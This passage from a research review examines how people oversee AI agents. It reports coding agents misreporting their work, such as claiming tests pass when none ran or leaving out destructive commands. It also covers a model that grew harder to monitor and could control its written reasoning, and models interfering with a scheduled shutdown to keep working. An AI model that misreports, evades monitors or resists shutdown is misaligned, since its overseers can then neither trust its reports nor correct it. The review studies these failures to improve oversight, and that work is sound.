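Naming the type of refusal can still help an attacker, who can infer from "not allowed" that a rule stopped the request and that different wording might succeed. But an attacker can often learn the same thing from a bare refusal or by trying several versions of a request. To hide it completely, the agent would have to give a false reason, such as a technical fault, or pretend to comply. Honest users would then waste time retrying or never learn that part of their task was missing. For most everyday tasks, naming the type seems worth the small risk,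 but it may be better to withhold the details of a safeguard.

The surrounding software can identify the type of stop itself when it has blocked a call or received an error. If the agent stops because it objects, has a question or believes it has finished, the user may have only the agent's own report of the reason.

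## Does the agent's own account match its actions?

Few people have time to read hundreds of tool calls, so they often judge an agent's work by what the agent wrote about it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Several assumed that the agent's actions matched its plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the steps. Others skimmed the agent's reasoning or its closing summary. One said he could glance at these and see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

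This saves a lot of effort, especially for developers who helped write the plan. But it compares the agent's work with its own words, and the same model produced both.

### One author for the work and the account

Most research on trust in machines is about displays that somebody designed, such as a fuel gauge. An engineer decides what the gauge measures and can test it against a known amount of fuel. A fault in the gauge has little to do with how well the engine runs.

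A single mistake can affect both an agent's work and its account of that work. If an agent misreads an error message as a success, it will move on to the next step and also tell the user that the failed step worked. Its self-report will be consistent with its later actions, so the user can't find the mistake by comparing the two.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks. It reports success after all of these, and also after 80% of its failures because it hasn't noticed them. By Bayes' rule, a report of success should raise the user's confidence that the task is complete from 90% to only 92%. Passing an independent test that accepts all correct work and 10% of faulty work would raise it to 99%.

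### Comparing the plan, the log and the self-report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far agents' accounts depart from their actions. They used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers agreed to contribute to. They took each agent's plan from its task lists and from sentences such as "I'll read the config", and its self-report from the last message of the session. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the prose into separate steps and claims, which the researchers labelled with the same six action types they used for tool calls.

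Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / number of planned steps

LCS (longest common subsequence) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come in between.

Omission is the share of tool calls that the self-report leaves out. Each claim can match at most one call:

omission = 1 − calls matched by a claim / all calls

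Repair measures whether the self-report resembles the plan more than the log:

repair = LCS(self-report, plan) / number of claims − LCS(self-report, log) / number of claims

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the self-report is closer to the plan.

For example, an agent might leave these records:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, network, write |
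| Self-report | "Edited the file and ran the tests" (write, execute) |

The longest sequence that the plan and the log share is "read, write", which is two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The claim about editing matches one of the five calls and the claim about tests matches none, so omission is 0.8. Both claims fit the plan but only one fits the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5.

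The agent planned to run the tests, never ran them, and reported that it had. Omission does not detect this false report, because it would still be 0.8 if the agent had written only "Edited the file", although repair would fall to 0.

### What the coding sessions contained

On average, self-reports referred to 9.4% of a session's tool calls. To estimate how much a reader could learn from the self-report alone, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave it to the same language model and asked for a list of the actions it implied, without guesses about what a competent agent would have done. They compared this list with the log using an F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that the list includes. The average score was 0.20 out of a possible 1.

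Agents' self-reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the work needed correction. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and average divergence was 0.36. Leaving the plan did not predict whether the developer would later change the code, so it was not a sign of bad work. But it does make the plan a poor substitute for checking what the agent did. When agents wrote both a task list and a prose plan, the two had little in common, so an observer might not know which one to check.

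Repair measures how much more closely an agent's self-report resembles its plan than its action log. The median was 0 and repair was positive in 39% of sessions, so self-reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. However, repair rose with divergence, or how far the agent departed from its plan (correlation 0.55). Self-reports tended to match the log more closely when agents followed their plans, and to look more like the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

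Part of this relationship is built into the formulas, which impose a limit:

repair ≤ divergence × number of planned steps / number of claims

If an agent follows its plan exactly, repair cannot be positive, whatever the agent writes. In the worked example, the limit on repair is 1/3 × 3/2, or 0.5, which the self-report reached. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after controlling for the lengths of the three records, but controlling for length does not remove the limit. Randomly swapping self-reports between sessions and repeating the calculation would show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas.

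The study has several other limitations:

- It covers only coding agents, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.
- The "reader" was a language model. A person who knows the project might recover more from a self-report, and one who skims it might recover less.
- A session can include several requests, each with its own closing message. The researchers used only the last message but compared it with every call in the session, so some "omitted" actions may appear in earlier messages.

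The researchers also used a language model to judge how many claims the log supported. The model and a human coder agreed on 55 of the 99 claims checked by hand, when chance alone would have produced about 45 agreements. The model judged 66 claims to be supported by the log, and the human only 36. The study therefore provides no reliable rate of false claims.

In some clear individual cases, an agent's account did not match its actions. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after running commands that only searched the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log contained no command to create one.

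### What should a summary leave out?

A good summary should omit most of an agent's actions. If an agent opened 30 files to find one line, a reader doesn't want all 30 listed. A typical session in the study had 59 tool calls and a self-report with four claims. Each claim can match only one call, so even a perfect self-report of that length would cover at most 7% of the log. The F1 score has a similar limit. A reader who correctly listed six of the 59 calls and nothing else would score only 0.18.

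Omission also counts every call equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose one of the 59 calls deleted a folder, and two self-reports each mention four calls, but only one report mentions the deletion. Both reports have an omission of 0.93, though the user would much rather receive the one that mentions the deletion.

Missing information matters if it would change what the user does next. A user would want to know if the agent deleted something or left a program running, or if a test failed or never ran. They would also want to know if the agent guessed at a fact, such as the youth ticket price in the aquarium task.

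*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which an agent claims that tests passed without running any, runs a destructive command without mentioning it, or edits files and then writes almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code did in two, while most of the other configurations never did. The numbers are too small to rank the agents, but this kind of count is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an agent's self-report than the share of tool calls the report mentions.

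### How often do agents misreport their work?

The best available estimate of how often coding agents misreport their work comes from Yang, He and colleagues' *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). They selected SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each and checked its claims against the records of the work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

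Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they support, so an unfaithful claim may still be true. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two people labelling them independently. The total also includes reports with claims the researchers could not settle, so the real share of reports with unfaithful claims may be higher.

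They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Some claims had more than one problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after pushing its code to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
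| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented a possible reason for silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version of a service was healthy, but the health check was for the old version |

Much of the work behind these claims was real. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests, so a user who looked would have found plenty of evidence of success. Sorting out a misleading report typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity.

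For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, usually by claiming success or completion too early. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check every part of a task. The agent replied that all ten parts were complete and the feature worked, but when the developer tried it, they got an error because the database lacked a required column.

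The 22.6% is a share of complaints, so it does not show how often self-reports are wrong. It leaves out false claims that developers missed or corrected without complaining. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints became less frequent overall, so misreporting may not have become more common. The rise was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked at code-editor and command-line agents separately. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents, and these agents made up more of the later data, which may explain part of the overall increase.

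The data in these studies overlap a good deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich relied on SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and it also supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed. The developers in SWE-chat volunteered to share their work on public projects, and agents may behave differently in private ones.

Experiments with set tasks suggest that some misreporting is avoidable. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. The whole experiment had 13 confirmed cases of agents claiming more than they had achieved.

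An agent's admission of failure may deserve more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build or improve other agents. It found nine unsupported final reports in these tasks, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In one unsupported report, the agent vouched for the final version of its program, although it had never run that version.

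Software can catch many misleading claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

### Does written reasoning show what drives an action?

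Many agents also write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act. It could be a better guide than a self-report because it may influence the action.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this influence by swapping agents' reasoning. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked. One small model moved the locked file in only 4 pairs when it used its own reasoning, but in 39 when it was given reasoning written for the unlocked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same affected the model's choice in at most 2 pairs. In this task, at least, the reasoning largely determined the action.

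*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated, but that those decisions did not always follow from the reasoning before them. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore expect the wrong action. The measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text, which shows how hard the mismatch is to measure.

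A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that affected the result. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, though both models are now old. Later research by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them, so omitting it does not make the whole explanation false.

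A plausible explanation may even make a violation harder to spot. Exame also reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in another's records. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records this comparison included or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. The two models were closely related, so they may have had the same blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. All the monitors were models, so the results may not apply to people.

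#### The change in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as promising but possibly fragile, and urges developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that cannot control what it writes in its reasoning should find it harder to hide something there. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

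According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI tested whether Astra and Sol would follow instructions to change how they wrote their reasoning. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra did so in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, so an observer would have had only the tool calls to judge by.

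OpenAI notes that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to evade them, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from OpenAI's technical report showing that monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard tests. A model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does.

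OpenAI expects the decline to continue. In a later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), its researchers found that stronger underlying models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. The researchers describe both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability.

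Training may also be able to reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that rewarding models for reasoning that is informative about their output improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. They set up these models to test the method, so it may not work as well on a large commercial agent.

Most users never see the agent's full reasoning. The few thinking passages in SWE-chat are so short that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suspect they are summaries, and summarizing could also lose information.

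## When do observers notice that something is wrong?

People are most likely to notice an agent's mistake when something visibly fails, such as a test or a payment. Errors that set off no warning are much easier to miss, and people who miss them often feel sure that the work is correct. Knowing the subject and looking at the right part of the work both help people notice errors. The software can also make errors easier or harder to notice, depending on when it asks for the user's judgement.

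### Why people miss silent errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Its code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent error in another two. In the remaining two, an error made a set of automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

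Participants easily spotted the errors that made the checks fail, but they left 43 of 71 silent errors in the finished code. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one.

Few of them had simply skipped checking. In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent error:

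| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In about four-fifths of the failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the error. Some participants asked the agent to handle unusual cases or to write the tests. That can work, but if the agent has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may contain the same mistake.

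Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked better indicated whether they had caught an error than their confidence did. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a 5-point scale for the task where they fixed the error. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested trace displays.

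The miss rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the errors in the billing task but only 8% of those in another task. Participants mostly examined a short piece of finished code rather than a long trace, so the experiment tests how well people judge an agent's work more than how well they read its actions.

### Does one failure make people more careful?

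A visible failure might prompt people to look more closely at what the agent does next. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and one recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more vigilant, but a single success may be enough to restore their trust.

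These counts are small, and the 11 attempts came from only six people. The 9% figure is also hard to explain by fading vigilance alone. If a warning simply wears off, people should return to roughly their usual level of care, and participants overall fixed about four in ten silent errors, whether these came before or after the visible failure. Differences in task difficulty do not seem to account for the gap, since it remained after the researchers adjusted for them, but chance might.

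There is better evidence that people learn from seeing their own results. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first half of the study and 18 of 35 in the second. They went beyond the required checks equally often in both halves (about 91% of attempts), but recognised the error more often in the second. Their confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and in ordinary work nobody gives people a list of the errors they missed.

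Personal experience can also mislead people about how noticeable failures are. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, asked participants to rate how noticeable various failures would be. Those who thought a failure was plausible but had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than those who had. One possible reason is that people can only remember the failures they noticed, so someone whose agent has failed silently may believe they have never experienced that failure.

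### Does expertise help?

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each with two silent errors to find, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Overall, skill correlated moderately with success (0.34), and the correlation was only just statistically significant.

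People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better or worse at finding errors than those who rarely did. This would make sense if finding an error depends mainly on knowing what correct work looks like, because a person can become very good at giving an agent instructions without learning much about refunds.

The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An agent makes this mismatch between confidence and experience easier to overlook, because it lets people produce work they could not have written themselves and may not be able to judge.

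Experts can be in the same position when they work outside their own field. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one experienced developer had used an agent to release a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed all the lines and thought they "looked legit". Another said he usually had to trust the model when it used a software library he didn't know.

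A third developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If both misread an ambiguous request in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Where people look

People watching an agent can notice less of what is around it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share their data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They approved the agent's actions by letting a recording continue and rejected them by skipping it.

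With supervision, people avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 kinds of task and less often in two. Avoidance stayed at 100% in the other four. With the pre-ticked boxes, for example, it rose from 33% to 80%.

But people did not notice more manipulative designs when they supervised an agent. They reported no awareness of one in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. They often avoided a manipulation because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They were watching recordings, so stopping had no downside, unlike abandoning a real purchase. The researchers had also picked the agent that was best at avoiding these designs, so the agent accounts for some of the avoided manipulations.

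Several people looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Others split their attention between the web page and the agent's written plan, or relied on the plan alone. The screen showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 of the 22 people said they had to guess its reasons. Trying to work out whether it had chosen a product because it was the cheapest left them with less attention for the page.

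A supervisor who looks busy may still miss an error. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed a silent error, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed one. They also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes rather than 5.8). They may have been reading the code and thinking about it, which keystroke records barely capture. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who was about to find an error.

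Most of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks that finished quickly, then reviewed the result. When they suspected a problem during a run, it was usually because of an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run or too many exchanges. One had learned to expect trouble after 30 minutes to an hour, when the agent would start doing things he had not asked for.

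Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is also difficult. One developer struggled to change a font size because he had not written the code and understood it only superficially. Others said they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. Many developers therefore treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but the silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also passed the checks.

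### Before the work or during it?

A supervisor can prevent a bad action by changing the agent's plan, or step in once the agent has started the action. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved.

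The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people faced a problematic action than on their ability to correct one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did much less to help people stop such an action once it was visible.

Both steps matter to the final result:

P(uncorrected problem) = P(problem occurs) × P(person fails to correct it)

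Suppose problems occur in 40% of runs and people fail to correct half of them, so 20% of runs end badly. A plan that halves the number of problems reduces this to 10%, even if people still fail to correct half of those that remain. The user is safer but no better at catching problems.

One likely reason for the difference is that people can read a plan and remove a bad step before anything has happened. During the run, they have to spot a risky action among many ordinary ones before it takes effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that people needed to recognise when their judgement was needed, as well as have the controls to intervene. No strategy was best on all of the participants' own ratings.

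The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues had reached a similar arrangement through experience. They put much of their effort into preparing for a run. They listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into pieces small enough to test. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed. One developer found that the agent rarely got "back on track", so he stopped it, rewrote his request and started again.

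### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission during a run, which should draw attention to the actions that matter. Participants in the study of manipulative websites almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. But they saw only a few such requests, while a coding agent may make dozens in a session.

For a long time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the blogger Changkun, users have even inserted their own code into Anthropic's desktop application to bypass the requests.

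The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an early Anthropic figure that people approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts it at 97%. These figures can't show on their own that people approve carelessly, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of requests, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

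A better test is to include commands known to be dangerous and count how many of them people block. According to Hyrax, a software site that reported on the change, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

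If these figures are right, approval requests gave users little protection. The decline over a session fits fatigue, but people who approve everything get through more requests, so they may be overrepresented among those who reach 50 requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used its comparison of manual and automatic review to justify making automatic review the default for most users.

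Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer might reject a plan because they prefer another design, but few people care how an agent lists a folder.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fatigue is part of a larger problem. They think the way companies now design agents gradually erodes the abilities people need to supervise them.

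Their argument starts from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures. An agent's user has to notice these failures while also doing their own task, following a rapid stream of text and answering repeated requests for approval. People in this position tend to rely on quick judgements, such as accepting an explanation because it reads well.

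Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well when they train later agents. If tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce them, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is an unreliable sign of correct work.

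The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Hyrax's figures suggest that people become less careful within a session. The claim that people lose skills over months relies mostly on studies of other uses of AI, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing but did not test whether anyone could find an agent's mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that frequent users of agents were worse at finding errors, although a single session with 36 people is a weak test of gradual decline. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not show that it has occurred.

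They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did improve within about an hour, but they could see their results.

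Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations provide some of that feedback by planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether reviewers find them. A reviewer who missed several could take a break, change tasks or retrain. The organisation could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance instead.

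### When is it reasonable not to check?

People have good reasons not to check everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that how closely practitioners supervise agents depends on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study reads every line of code that other systems will depend on, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers regard such shortcuts as sensible adaptations to limited time and information, rather than laziness.

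A simple calculation supports them. A check is worth making when:

p × d × L > c

A check is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the work contains an error, *d* is the probability that the check will lead the person to find and fix it, *L* is the loss from leaving the error in place, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of tasks, and a ten-minute check catches 40% of errors. The check is worthwhile only if an error would do more harm than losing 10 / (0.05 × 0.4), or 500, minutes. Errors in most small edits wouldn't be that harmful, but a payment to the wrong person might be.

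A well-chosen test that catches 80% of errors in the same ten minutes becomes worthwhile at 250 minutes. Beginners' checks find fewer errors, so by the same formula checking is less often worth their time, and more of the agent's mistakes get through. They may do better to ask someone who knows the subject or to avoid delegating work where a mistake would have serious consequences.

To check selectively, users also need to know roughly how often the agent is wrong, which is hard to learn from everyday use. If an agent makes errors in 10 of every 100 tasks and its user notices 40% of them, the user will count only four, conclude that the agent is wrong 4% of the time, and check less than they should. An agent that makes mostly silent errors could therefore appear to be one of the most reliable.

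To correct this, a user could occasionally pick a finished task at random and examine it thoroughly, even when nothing seems wrong. Random checks would give a fairer estimate of *p* than the errors the user happens to notice, and would also show which kinds of mistake the usual checks miss.

The software needs a way to decide which actions need a person's attention. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a specific form of supervision for each kind of consequential action, such as payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to other people. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly recommends explicit rules for when an agent should stop and ask, for use by people who supervise many agents at once and can't review every decision. These rules should be based on how disruptive an interruption would be compared with the risk of letting the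 agent continue.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many requests to a reviewer can make a system less safe, because the reviewer's attention is limited. An attacker could exploit this by sending so many requests that the reviewer stops reading them.

Rules based on the type of action will still miss errors that look harmless. An agent that guessed the price of a child's aquarium ticket would not have triggered a request for approval, because it did not pay for, delete or send anything. *CURA* (2026) proposes a separate alarm that monitors an agent's calls and screenshots for departures from what is normal in successful runs. The alarm could reveal some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it would be less likely to catch an agent that follows the usual steps while searching for apartments in the wrong city.

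## Can investigators establish why an agent acted?

After an agent does something wrong, the people responsible for it usually want to know why, because the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose an agent deletes a user's only backup. It may have misunderstood which backups the user meant, it may have needed disk space for its next step, or it may have been removing evidence of an earlier mistake. Clearer instructions would prevent the misunderstanding, and a larger disk would prevent the shortage, but nobody should keep using an agent that destroys evidence.

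A complete action log would show what the agent deleted and when, but it could be identical in all three cases. Inverse planning does not help, because it cannot distinguish between goals that make the same actions equally likely. Investigators need other evidence, such as what the agent wrote or how it behaves when the situation changes. They often call the agent's reason for acting a motive. The word can mean just that the behaviour serves some goal, without implying that the agent wants things as a person does.

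### Why did some models interfere with a shutdown?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that their computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on working.

This looks like self-preservation, but it could also be a way to finish the maths. Palisade's researchers favoured the second explanation. They also tried asking the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished the task, telling it that it must, and, in the firmest version, adding that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer instructions made interference less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models often interfered even with the firmest wording.

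Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then examined the same situation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their reply, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), reports that the model's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped interfering. They argue that the original instructions gave the model two conflicting demands without making clear which mattered more.

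The two groups largely agree about the goal, since Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models were trying to survive. But they disagreed that unclear instructions were a sufficient explanation, and said that the wording that eliminated interference in Google DeepMind's tests had not eliminated it in theirs. Even the milder instructions were fairly clear. An office worker told to leave when the fire alarm rings, even with work unfinished, would not normally disable the alarm.

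Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instructions were, and it also varied substantially between models.

The position of the instruction also mattered. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This surprised the researchers because developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more weight. A model that was merely unsure which instruction took priority should have been more likely to obey the one in the system prompt. Unclear priorities probably explain some of the interference, but they do not easily explain this result.

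### Changing the situation

Repeating a trial shows how often a behaviour occurs but may not help identify the motive. Suppose a model would interfere in 30% of trials whether its goal was to finish the task or to keep running. An observer who initially considers the two goals equally likely will still think so after a thousand trials.

Now suppose the researchers schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. A model that only needed to finish the task might interfere in 2% of these trials, while one whose goal was to keep running would still interfere in 30%. If the model allows the shutdown ten times in a row, the probability that its goal was to finish the task rises from 0.50 to 0.97:

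0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 0.70¹⁰) ≈ 0.97

Other changes would also separate the two goals:

| Change | If the goal is to finish the task | If the goal is to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the last problem | Little or no interference | Interference continues |
| Another copy of the model will finish the problems | Less interference | Interference continues |
| A time limit ends the task but leaves the model running | Interference with the time limit | No interference |
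| The instructions give the shutdown priority | Less interference if the model follows clear instructions | Less interference if the model follows clear instructions |

The last change, which was central to the dispute, is the least useful for identifying the goal because it tests whether a clear instruction can override the goal, whatever the goal is. Gemini's obedience is good evidence against a drive to survive that outweighs explicit orders, but a weaker drive could have produced the same result. And a model that disobeys even the firmest instruction might be doing so because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks.

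The researchers had also given the model the goal of finishing the task. A model could resist a shutdown to finish that one task without having any general tendency to protect itself. To look for a general tendency, researchers could remove the task, or train a model to have a goal and see whether it resists a shutdown that would prevent it from reaching the goal.

In these experiments, changing a test may have effects that its designers did not intend. For example, moving an instruction to the system prompt changed the models' behaviour, even though it should not change the instruction's meaning. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

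### Lessons from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They warn that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

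In the best-known ape anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. After studying video recordings, he concluded that Nim was largely imitating and responding to his teachers.

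A striking transcript from an AI agent can mislead in the same way. If researchers run a thousand trials and publish only the one in which a model seems to plot against them, readers cannot tell how common the behaviour is or whether an ordinary explanation fits it equally well. Readers need to know how many trials the researchers ran, how the model behaved in similar situations without the supposed motive, and what result would have counted against the interpretation.

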